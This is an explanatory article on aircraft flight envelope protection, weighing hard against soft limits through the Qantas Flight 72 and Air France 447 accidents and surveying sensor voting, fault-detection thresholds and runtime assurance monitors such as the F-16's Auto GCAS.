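Pilots tend to favour the kind of limit they fly with. Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995), in *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, surveyed 132 airline pilots for NASA. (This Rogers is not the union captain.) One question asked whether an automatic system should prevent the aircraft from leaving its envelope, scored as 1, or warn the crew without restricting them, scored as 5:

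| Aircraft flown | Pilots | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | 46 | 2.67 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 47 | 3.45 |
| McDonnell Douglas MD-11 | 39 | 3.59 |

The A320 was the only one of the three aircraft with limits that pilots could not override, and its pilots were the only group to lean towards prevention. They differed significantly from the other groups in statistical terms. But all three averages are close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the survey can't separate the effect of experience from other differences between the groups. The pilots were volunteers, each paid $150.

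Pilots in the survey also ranked 11 qualities of automation. "Dependable" came first and "predictable" second, both for good automation and for trustworthy automation. "Subordinate", meaning under the pilot's authority, came sixth and eighth respectively. These pilots apparently cared more about whether the automation worked than about whether they could overrule it.

A 2010 survey of 74 mostly German airline pilots asked about trust in cockpit systems, though not about hard and soft limits. *HMIAC*, by Kappenberger and Stepniczka, reports that over 90% of both Airbus and Boeing pilots trusted their systems, although 53% of the Airbus pilots and 80% of the Boeing pilots had seen incorrect instrument readings. In unexpected or critical situations, nearly 90% said they mostly trusted their own assessment, and about 70% said they mostly trusted the information from the systems. A hard limit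 always gives that information priority over the pilot's assessment. When asked what was missing from the flight deck, pilots consistently mentioned an angle-of-attack display, which would help them judge whether a protection was acting correctly.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to give pilots of hard-limited aircraft some of the warning that a Boeing control column provides. In *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (2019), Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulated A320 through windshear and icing, with forces on the sidestick signalling how close they were to the limits. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection*, reports that an earlier design, which used vibrations, might help in training but brought no improvement the first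 time pilots met an emergency. The first encounter matters most, since few airline pilots face the same emergency twice. The researchers then designed a stick that guides the pilot away from the limit and tested it with 36 private pilots.

### Sullivan's objection

Sullivan told the Illawarra Mercury that modern airliners are "super-safe", but he objects to how they fail. After the A320 groundings of November 2025, he told Travel Weekly that computer-controlled aircraft are "easier to fly but harder to save". When the automation malfunctions, he said, pilots enter a "no man's land" that their training may not have covered. Some of the press went further, and RealKM (2017), a knowledge management magazine, called the coverage of "psycho" automation strongly emotive.

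After the accident, Airbus and the ATSB tried to keep false data from reaching the protection. Airbus kept the limit hard, and the ATSB's lessons for designers concern data checks and testing, not the pilot's authority. This approach addresses Sullivan's complaint about Flight 72 itself but not his wider point, because the next false input may be one that no engineer has foreseen.

An override would have helped little in the first dive. Even if the aircraft had responded to Sullivan's first pull on the sidestick, he would have gained only about 0.8 seconds, and many unbelted passengers were probably leaving their seats by then.

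An override could have helped much more with the second dive, which came 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. A switch that removed the protections for the rest of the flight would have prevented that dive, and the crew would not have had to plan for a third one near the ground. But to use it, they would have had to suspect the protections, and Sullivan blamed the computer that the crew had just reset. They would also have had to fly without protections while receiving false stall and overspeed warnings. The emergency procedure that EASA ordered after Lufthansa 1829 amounts to an override of this kind.

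### When the protection withdraws

Air France Flight 447 shows the risk of the opposite policy. On 1 June 2009, less than eight months after Flight 72, the A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its airspeed probes iced up. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its angle-of-attack protection.

The BEA found that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

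On Flight 447, the airspeeds were wrong for less than a minute, and the angle-of-attack vanes were working. The airspeed fault still led the computers to withdraw the protection that could have prevented the stall, whereas on Flight 72 they kept the protection running on a false angle of attack.

The stall warning had a similar weakness. The system treated angles of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

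Hard limits may make this kind of failure more dangerous. A pilot who has learned that full back stick is safe needs to notice when it no longer is. Airbus now tells crews to start the stall recovery procedure at any stall warning, because the warning may mean that the aircraft has left normal law. No one has established that the pilot of Flight 447 was relying on the protection. Soft limits can also disappear. Bartley explains that the 777 drops to a mode without envelope protection if it loses all its air data.

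Airbus has since moved towards keeping some protection in place. Airbus says its new pitch limitation in alternate law sets one limit on the pitch the pilot can reach by holding the stick back and another on the pitch the aircraft will hold with the stick centred. Both limits vary with altitude and apply only when the flaps and landing gear are retracted.

### A break-even rate

The choice between hard and soft limits can be written as a comparison of rates. A hard limit does more good than harm if:

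T × A > F × D

If a protection correctly activates and prevents a crash T times per flight hour, averting harm A each time, and activates falsely F times per flight hour, doing harm D each time, the harm it averts equals the harm it does when T = F × D / A.

For the A330 and A340, the one known false activation of the Flight 72 kind in 28 million hours gives an estimate of F. For the harm, suppose that a stall kills 228 people, as on Flight 447, and that a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death. The 12 serious injuries on Flight 72 then equal 1.2 deaths. These figures are illustrative:

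| Harm done by one false activation | Break-even rate of crashes prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.2 deaths, as on Flight 72 | One per 5.3 billion flight hours |
| 10 deaths | One per 640 million flight hours |
| 228 deaths, as many as the stall | One per 28 million flight hours |

By the figures in the first row, the hard limit would be worth having if it had at least a 1 in 190 chance of preventing one such crash during those 28 million hours.

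A single event gives only a rough estimate of F. Across the 95% range calculated earlier, the break-even rate in the first row could be anywhere from one crash per 210 billion hours to one per 950 million. F also leaves out false activations from other causes, such as the one caused by frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829, which could have done far more harm at low altitude.

T should include only crashes that a soft limit would not have prevented. Most pilots who feel the controls grow heavy will stop pulling. No one has measured how many would keep pulling until the aircraft stalls, and that number affects the result more than any other in the formula.

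Some evidence suggests that it is not negligible. The same 28 million hours include Flight 447, whose A330 crew stalled the aircraft during the small part of the fleet's flying time spent outside normal law. They ignored a stall warning, but they had no heavy control column to resist them, and the failure that removed the protection also confused them.

The industry has not settled on one design. A safety recommendation reproduced in SKYbrary's *SE040* calls for new airliners to have protection against low speed, steep bank and uneven thrust "using hard or soft limits". Rogers proposed combining the two, with a hard limit that the pilot can switch off with a button on the controls. A startled pilot could still pull fully back without stalling, and a pilot could switch off a protection that kept activating falsely. The button would save lives only if pilots pressed it more often against false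 activations than true ones, which depends on whether they can tell the two apart in a few seconds.

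## How can a protection tell that its data are false?

A computer can test a sensor reading against what is physically possible, against other sensors, or against an estimate from different measurements. Each test misses some false values and rejects some true ones.

### Limits on range and rate, and a comparison with pitch

The ATSB named three additions that, in hindsight, would have removed the A330's flaw or reduced its effect: limits on the range of each input angle, limits on how fast each angle may change, and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. It explained that designers don't add every possible check because each one uses processing time, adds complexity and may introduce new errors. Engineers therefore need a reason to include a check, and Airbus had not seen a reason to include these.

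The rate check would have caught the start of every large spike. The ADIRU sends the angle 16 times a second, so a jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between two outputs means:

(50.6 − 2.3) / (1/16 s) ≈ 770 degrees per second

No airliner can do this. In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024) simulated an F-16 fighter and assumed its pilot could command a nose-up pitch rate of at most 25 degrees per second.

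The limit can't be that low, because a gust changes the angle of attack without moving the nose. At Flight 72's true airspeed of about 470 knots, a 30-knot updraught adds 3.7 degrees. If it arrived between two outputs, the angle would seem to change at almost 60 degrees per second. A limit of 100 degrees per second would let the gust through and still reject the spike. These figures are illustrative.

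The effectiveness of a rate check also depends on which earlier value the computer uses for comparison. If it uses the last value it accepted, the test weakens as that value ages. A change of 48.3 degrees over the 1.2-second memorisation period is only 40 degrees per second, so the false sample that caused the first dive would have passed. If the computer compares each output with the one just before it, it detects the jump, but the rest of the spike is a steady 50.6 degrees and looks normal. The computer would have to reject the sensor's data until the reading jumped back. A rate check also cannot detect a frozen vane, because its reading changes too little.

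Even if the A330 had applied its 30-degree limit to each sensor separately, the 16.9-degree spikes would have passed. Such a limit would also discard true readings in a deep stall. The French investigators found that Air France 447's angle of attack stayed above 35 degrees after the aircraft stalled.

The comparison with pitch relies on geometry. With the wings level and no vertical wind:

angle of attack ≈ pitch − flight path angle

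A computer can check the angle of attack against the pitch and the flight path angle, which is the slope of the climb or descent. It can work out the flight path angle from vertical speed and airspeed. In level flight this angle is zero, so the angle of attack equals the pitch. If Flight 72 had really had an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees at its cruising pitch, it would have been descending at about 48 degrees, yet its altitude was steady. The computers would have needed pitch and speed from another unit to run this check, because every air and inertial value the recorders took from the failing unit had spikes.

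*Full-Envelope Flight Control for Compound Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (2023) uses the same geometry to fly drones that have no angle-of-attack sensor. The method assumes that the wind is horizontal and the sideslip small, so at Flight 72's speed a 20-knot updraught would make the estimated angle of attack wrong by about 2.4 degrees. That error is about as large as the normal cruise angle of 2 to 3 degrees, but much smaller than a 48-degree spike.

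### What voting can settle

Voting needs no model of the aircraft. In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, AP, Babu and John (2025) worked out what voting can establish and checked their proofs by computer.

Voting rules assume that a healthy sensor reads within some margin of the true value. Two healthy sensors can then differ by at most twice that margin, so a larger difference means that at least one is faulty. A smaller difference doesn't prove that both are healthy. Suppose the margin is 1 degree, one sensor reads 5 degrees and the others read 3. If the true angle is 4, all the sensors are healthy. If it is 2, the first sensor is faulty, with an error of 3 degrees. The readings are the same in both cases, so no voting rule can tell them apart.

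Identifying larger errors requires a majority of correct sensors. If up to *m* sensors may be wrong without reporting it, the voter needs at least 2*m* + 1 sensors that report no fault. If four sensors split two against two, the voter cannot determine which pair is right. Three sensors can handle one hidden fault, but two, as on the redesigned MCAS, can only reveal a disagreement. The value of *m* is an assumption, and it was wrong on XL Airways Germany 888T and Lufthansa 1829, where two vanes froze together and the vote removed the correct sensor.

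The voter that AP and colleagues built keeps its previous output when the current reading fails the comparison, much as the A330 did during its memorisation period. But every new reading must pass before it replaces the old one, so the voter never uses an unchecked sample. It also passes on the age of its output and a status showing whether that output is reliable. It permanently excludes a sensor only after enough consecutive faulty readings, and one good reading resets the count. A unit like Flight 72's could therefore stay in use for the whole flight, although the voter would discard each spike.

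The proof leaves out Byzantine faults, in which a unit sends different values to different receivers. Something similar happened on Flight 72 when the two channels of a primary computer calculated different angles from the same spikes.

The number of sensors that must agree sets the balance between false and missed activations. Suppose that in any hour each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high and the same chance of reading falsely low, and that faults are independent:

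| The protection acts when | Chance of a false activation per hour | Chance that it would miss a real stall |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads high, with no other fitted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Either of two reads high | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Both of two read high | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| Two of three read high | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 3.3 billion |

Two out of three looks best by far, but that result depends heavily on the vanes failing independently. If one sensor fault in 100 had a cause that affected a second vane in the same way, such as water freezing in both, the chance of a matching pair of faults would be about 1 in 10 million per hour, over 300 times the figure in the last row. More vanes of the same kind would help little, because the same ice could stop them too.

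### Estimating the angle from other measurements

A computer can check an angle-of-attack sensor against an estimate calculated from instruments that fail for different reasons, a method engineers call analytical redundancy. The computer subtracts the estimate from the sensor's reading and treats the sensor as faulty if the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold.

*Augmented Imagefication* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a paper on air data faults, cites the 737 MAX accidents as evidence that redundant sensors are not enough. The original MCAS did not compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so the frozen vanes on the two A320-family aircraft are better evidence.

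One estimate starts from lift. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives the lift coefficient, a measure of how hard the wing is working, as:

C_L = m n g / (½ ρ V² S)

Here *m* is the aircraft's mass, *n* the load factor, *g* gravity, *ρ* the air density, *V* the true airspeed and *S* the wing area. Below the speed of sound, the paper models this coefficient as a straight line in the angle of attack *α*:

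C_L = C_L0 + a₀ α / √(1 − M²)

*M* is the Mach number. *C_L0* is the lift coefficient at zero angle and *a₀* sets the slope of the line, and engineers fit both to flight data. Solving for the angle gives:

α = (C_L − C_L0) √(1 − M²) / a₀

On Flight 72, this estimate would have stayed near the true angle of attack before the first dive, because the wings were carrying the aircraft's weight at a steady 1 g.

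A 5% error in mass changes C_L by 5%, but a 5% error in airspeed changes it by about 10%, because the speed is squared. Ice on the wing or a change of flap setting alters the fitted constants. The most serious limit is that lift falls again beyond the critical angle, so the same lift corresponds to two angles, and the formula returns the lower one. The estimate can therefore expose a false high reading in cruise, but it cannot confirm a real stall. If designers let it override the protection, it could block the protection just after the aircraft stalled.

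Another estimate uses the inertial instruments. Zhao and colleagues set out the full equation for how the angle changes. With the wings level, no sideslip and a small angle of attack, it reduces to:

rate of change of α ≈ pitch rate − g (n − cos γ) / V

The angle of attack grows when the nose rotates upward faster than the flight path curves upward, so its rate of change is the pitch rate minus the rate of change of the flight path angle, *γ*. This equation stays valid through a stall, but it gives only the change in angle. The computer therefore has to add up small changes from a known starting angle, and their errors add up too. At Flight 72's speed, an accelerometer error of one thousandth of a g would shift the estimate by about 0.14 degrees a minute, or 8 degrees an hour. The method is therefore good for checking a jump over a few seconds but poor for checking a slow drift.

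All these estimates need airspeed. Flight 72's failing unit sent false airspeeds along with its false angles, and Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings to ice. An airspeed estimate based on a different physical principle would help. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) calculates a drone's airspeed from its propeller's speed and power draw, without an air probe. Its errors were small and appeared mainly at large angles of attack, because the method assumes the angle is small.

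*Pitot-Aided Attitude and Air Velocity Estimation with Almost Global Asymptotic Stability Guarantees* (2026) estimates a drone's full air velocity, which includes the angle of attack, from one airspeed probe and inertial data. The researchers tested it on data from a real flight but compared the results with the autopilot's own estimate, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a vane.

The idea has reached airliners with the Boeing 737-10, which the FAA certified in October 2026. According to ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026), the aircraft has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Boeing will make standard on every MAX model. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. A US law of December 2022 calls for a "synthetic" enhanced system, which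 calculates an angle from other measurements, and for a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. Sullivan's crew had no way to shut off these alerts and heard both until after landing.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Once a computer has a residual, it needs a threshold for declaring a fault. Many systems use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts each measurement from the previous ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) describes the usual test. The filter squares the difference between prediction and measurement, scales it by the expected uncertainty, and declares a fault if the result exceeds the threshold. Running the test for each sensor identifies the faulty one, and the filter continues with the others.

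*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of spacecraft that carry many sensors, gives the chances of a false alarm and of a detection for a single test:

P(false alarm) = 2Q(γ / σ)

P(detection) = Q((γ − μ) / σ) + Q((γ + μ) / σ)

In these formulas, *γ* is the threshold, not the flight path angle. *σ* is the normal spread of the residual, *μ* is the shift that the fault causes, and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its average. The spacecraft in the study test 100,000 channels every second. Limiting false alerts to one every ten days requires a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations, which can hide faults that develop slowly.

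A flight computer that tests three sensors 25 times a second runs 270,000 tests an hour. By the same formulas, it needs a threshold of about 7.3 standard deviations to reject a healthy sensor no more than once in 10 million hours. At that threshold, it would detect a shift of ten standard deviations in 99.7% of samples, but a shift of five in only about 1%. This calculation assumes that samples are independent and that errors follow a normal distribution far out into its tails, neither of which holds exactly for real sensors.

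Requiring several alarms in a row allows a lower threshold. According to *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), requiring *K* consecutive alarms reduces a false alarm rate of *α* per sample to roughly *α* to the power *K* and adds at least *K* − 1 samples of delay. With a 1% rate, six false alarms in a row would occur about once in a trillion, and at 25 samples a second the extra delay is only 0.2 seconds. But the rule works only against faults that last. The A330 rejected a unit after a full second of deviation, and Flight 72's spikes kept ending sooner. To catch such a fault, the computer has to count alarms over a longer period, whether or not they are consecutive.

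Recent tests show how much detection depends on the size of the fault:

- **Simulated systems.** *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) presents a test whose false alarm rate stays fixed whatever state the system starts in, which its researchers checked with 4,000 fault-free trials at each setting. The chance of detecting a fault rose as more of the fault became visible in the data, and levelled off at 0.96.
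- **Jet engine sensors.** *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes an experiment on simulated turbofan data with one drifting or jumping sensor at a time. The method detected 36.9% of the 10,707 faulty samples, but only 4.5% of those with the smallest errors. When it raised an alarm on a faulty sample, it named the right sensor 89.4% of the time.
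- **Drone propellers.** *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 20.4% when its method catches 80% of damaged blades. Catching 90% raises the rate to 46.0%, and catching 95% raises it to 69.4%. The three older methods in the comparison did worse at every level.

The drone researchers consider 20.4% acceptable for a monitor because a missed fault is worse than a needless inspection. That rate would be unusable in a function that moves an airliner's elevators. The low figure for engine sensors is less discouraging than it looks, since many of those samples came from the start of a drift, when the error was still too small to matter.

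Earlier studies tested neural networks on aircraft data. Zhao and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.7% in detecting air data faults. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors*, reached 98.9% across four aircraft, with a running time of 26 milliseconds. Accuracy combines false alarms with missed faults, so it does not show how often a network would reject a working sensor. If such a network decided once a second and erred in 1.1% of decisions during normal flight, it would raise about 40 false alarms an hour. Li and colleagues note that previous similar studies used one sample a second over 30 seconds. Half-second spikes could fall between those samples, as many did on Flight 72's recorder.

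Large, abrupt errors such as Flight 72's are easier to detect than errors that are small, slow or shared by several sensors. Even a small error can trigger a protection, because its threshold may lie only a few degrees above the normal angle of attack.

### Limiting the harm when detection fails

Some false data will get through any filter, so designers also limit what a protection can do with them. Each limit has a price in real stalls:

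| Measure | Likely effect on Flight 72 | Cost in missed or weaker activations |
|---|---|---|
| Less authority | With about 6° of elevator in place of 10°, unbelted people mid-cabin would have been nearly weightless but not thrown upward as hard | The nose comes down more slowly in a real stall |
| A time limit, then a fresh check | The command could have ended after about half a second | Low if the new data are good; if a sensor fails during a real stall, the protection stops early |
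| One activation per event | Would not have prevented the second dive | No further help if the stall continues |
| A second source that must agree | Would have prevented both dives | One sensor stuck low disables the protection |
| Withdrawal, with notice to the pilots | Would have prevented both dives if the early spikes had triggered it | No protection until the data recover, or for the rest of the flight |

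In Airbus's reconstruction, the spike misled the computers for only the first 0.4 seconds of the 1.8-second command. With a time limit of half a second, a check of the raw readings would have shown all three sensors in agreement. By then, however, the elevators, moving at 15 degrees per second, would already have moved about 7 degrees, so the limit would have shortened the dive much more than it softened the first jolt.

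Waiting before the first movement avoids that jolt but leaves less margin in a real stall. If a hard pull raises the angle of attack by 5 degrees per second, a delay of 1.2 seconds lets it grow by 6 degrees. The A330's protections use thresholds set for an aircraft that normally cruises at 2 to 3 degrees, so that delay could use up most of the margin before the stall.

Limiting the protection to one activation per event works when a vane is stuck high, as on the two 737 MAX flights, because the reading never returns to normal and the protection never rearms. Flight 72's readings returned to normal after each spike, so every spike would have counted as a new event. A limit on activations per flight, or a rule that the pilots must reset the function, would handle both kinds of fault, but either would leave the aircraft unprotected in a second real stall.

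The A330 already had limits of this kind, such as its cap on the elevator command, and they probably helped prevent deaths. But the crew had no indication that a protection had moved the elevators, or of what data it had acted on.

The US Air Force took more care over this when it fitted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to the F-16. The system rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The system must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It must notify the pilot when a manoeuvre begins and ends, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

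Under that ordering, the system will miss some activations so that pilots will trust it. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. So the designers asked test pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, and set the system to act only after an alert pilot would have, within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. In May 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

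### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a person, a complicated program or a neural network. The monitor passes the controller's commands through while the aircraft is in a safe state and substitutes those of a backup when a safety limit is near. Hobbs and colleagues count flight envelope protection as one application. In the A330, the pilots are the controller and the protections are the monitor and backup.

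With runtime assurance, engineers have to prove only the monitor and the backup safe, and the proof holds however complex the controller becomes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In its case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) applies runtime assurance to neural networks that control spacecraft.

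The approach has also worked on a fighter. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fitted a monitor to the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and flew it in September 2024. Test pilots tried to break limits on altitude, load and airspace. The system completed all 14 test points, though it exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g.

Their monitor blends the pilot's command with the backup's, gradually giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears the limit. In the altitude test the pilot always kept some control, whereas on Flight 72 the sidestick briefly had none. But when the pilot kept pushing at the limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and near the altitude floor the system intervened earlier than it needed to. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less authority, but chose not to.

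The safety proof in such systems covers the monitor's logic and its model of the aircraft, but it assumes that the measured state is correct. If the maximum measurement error is known, engineers can shrink the safe region by that amount. With a floor of 18,700 feet and an altitude error of up to 200 feet, the monitor must treat 18,900 feet as the floor, and the pilot loses 200 feet of usable altitude. No such margin could have covered an error of 48 degrees in an angle that is normally between 1 and 10 degrees.

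Monitors therefore need to check their own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues recommend watching for components that stop sending a regular signal and testing whether incoming data lie in a reasonable range. In their example, a failed inertial unit must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A range test alone would not prevent this, because aircraft can fly upside down, so a false reading of that attitude would still be within range.

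If the monitor and the controller use the same angle-of-attack measurement, one false value causes errors in both. Catak and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to train an envelope protection that takes the measured angle as an input. That protection would be just as exposed to false data as the A330's. Separate sensors for the monitor would at least reveal a disagreement between the two measurements.

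Auto GCAS can stand down when its data are doubtful because a trained pilot is still flying. If a monitor supervises a learned controller with no pilot on board, standing down leaves the unverified controller in charge. The monitor's designers could instead provide a backup that needs neither airspeed nor angle of attack, such as holding a fixed pitch and thrust. Airline pilots do much the same when their airspeeds become unreliable. This backup would keep an aircraft in cruise flying safely for some time, but it would not recover one that had already stalled.
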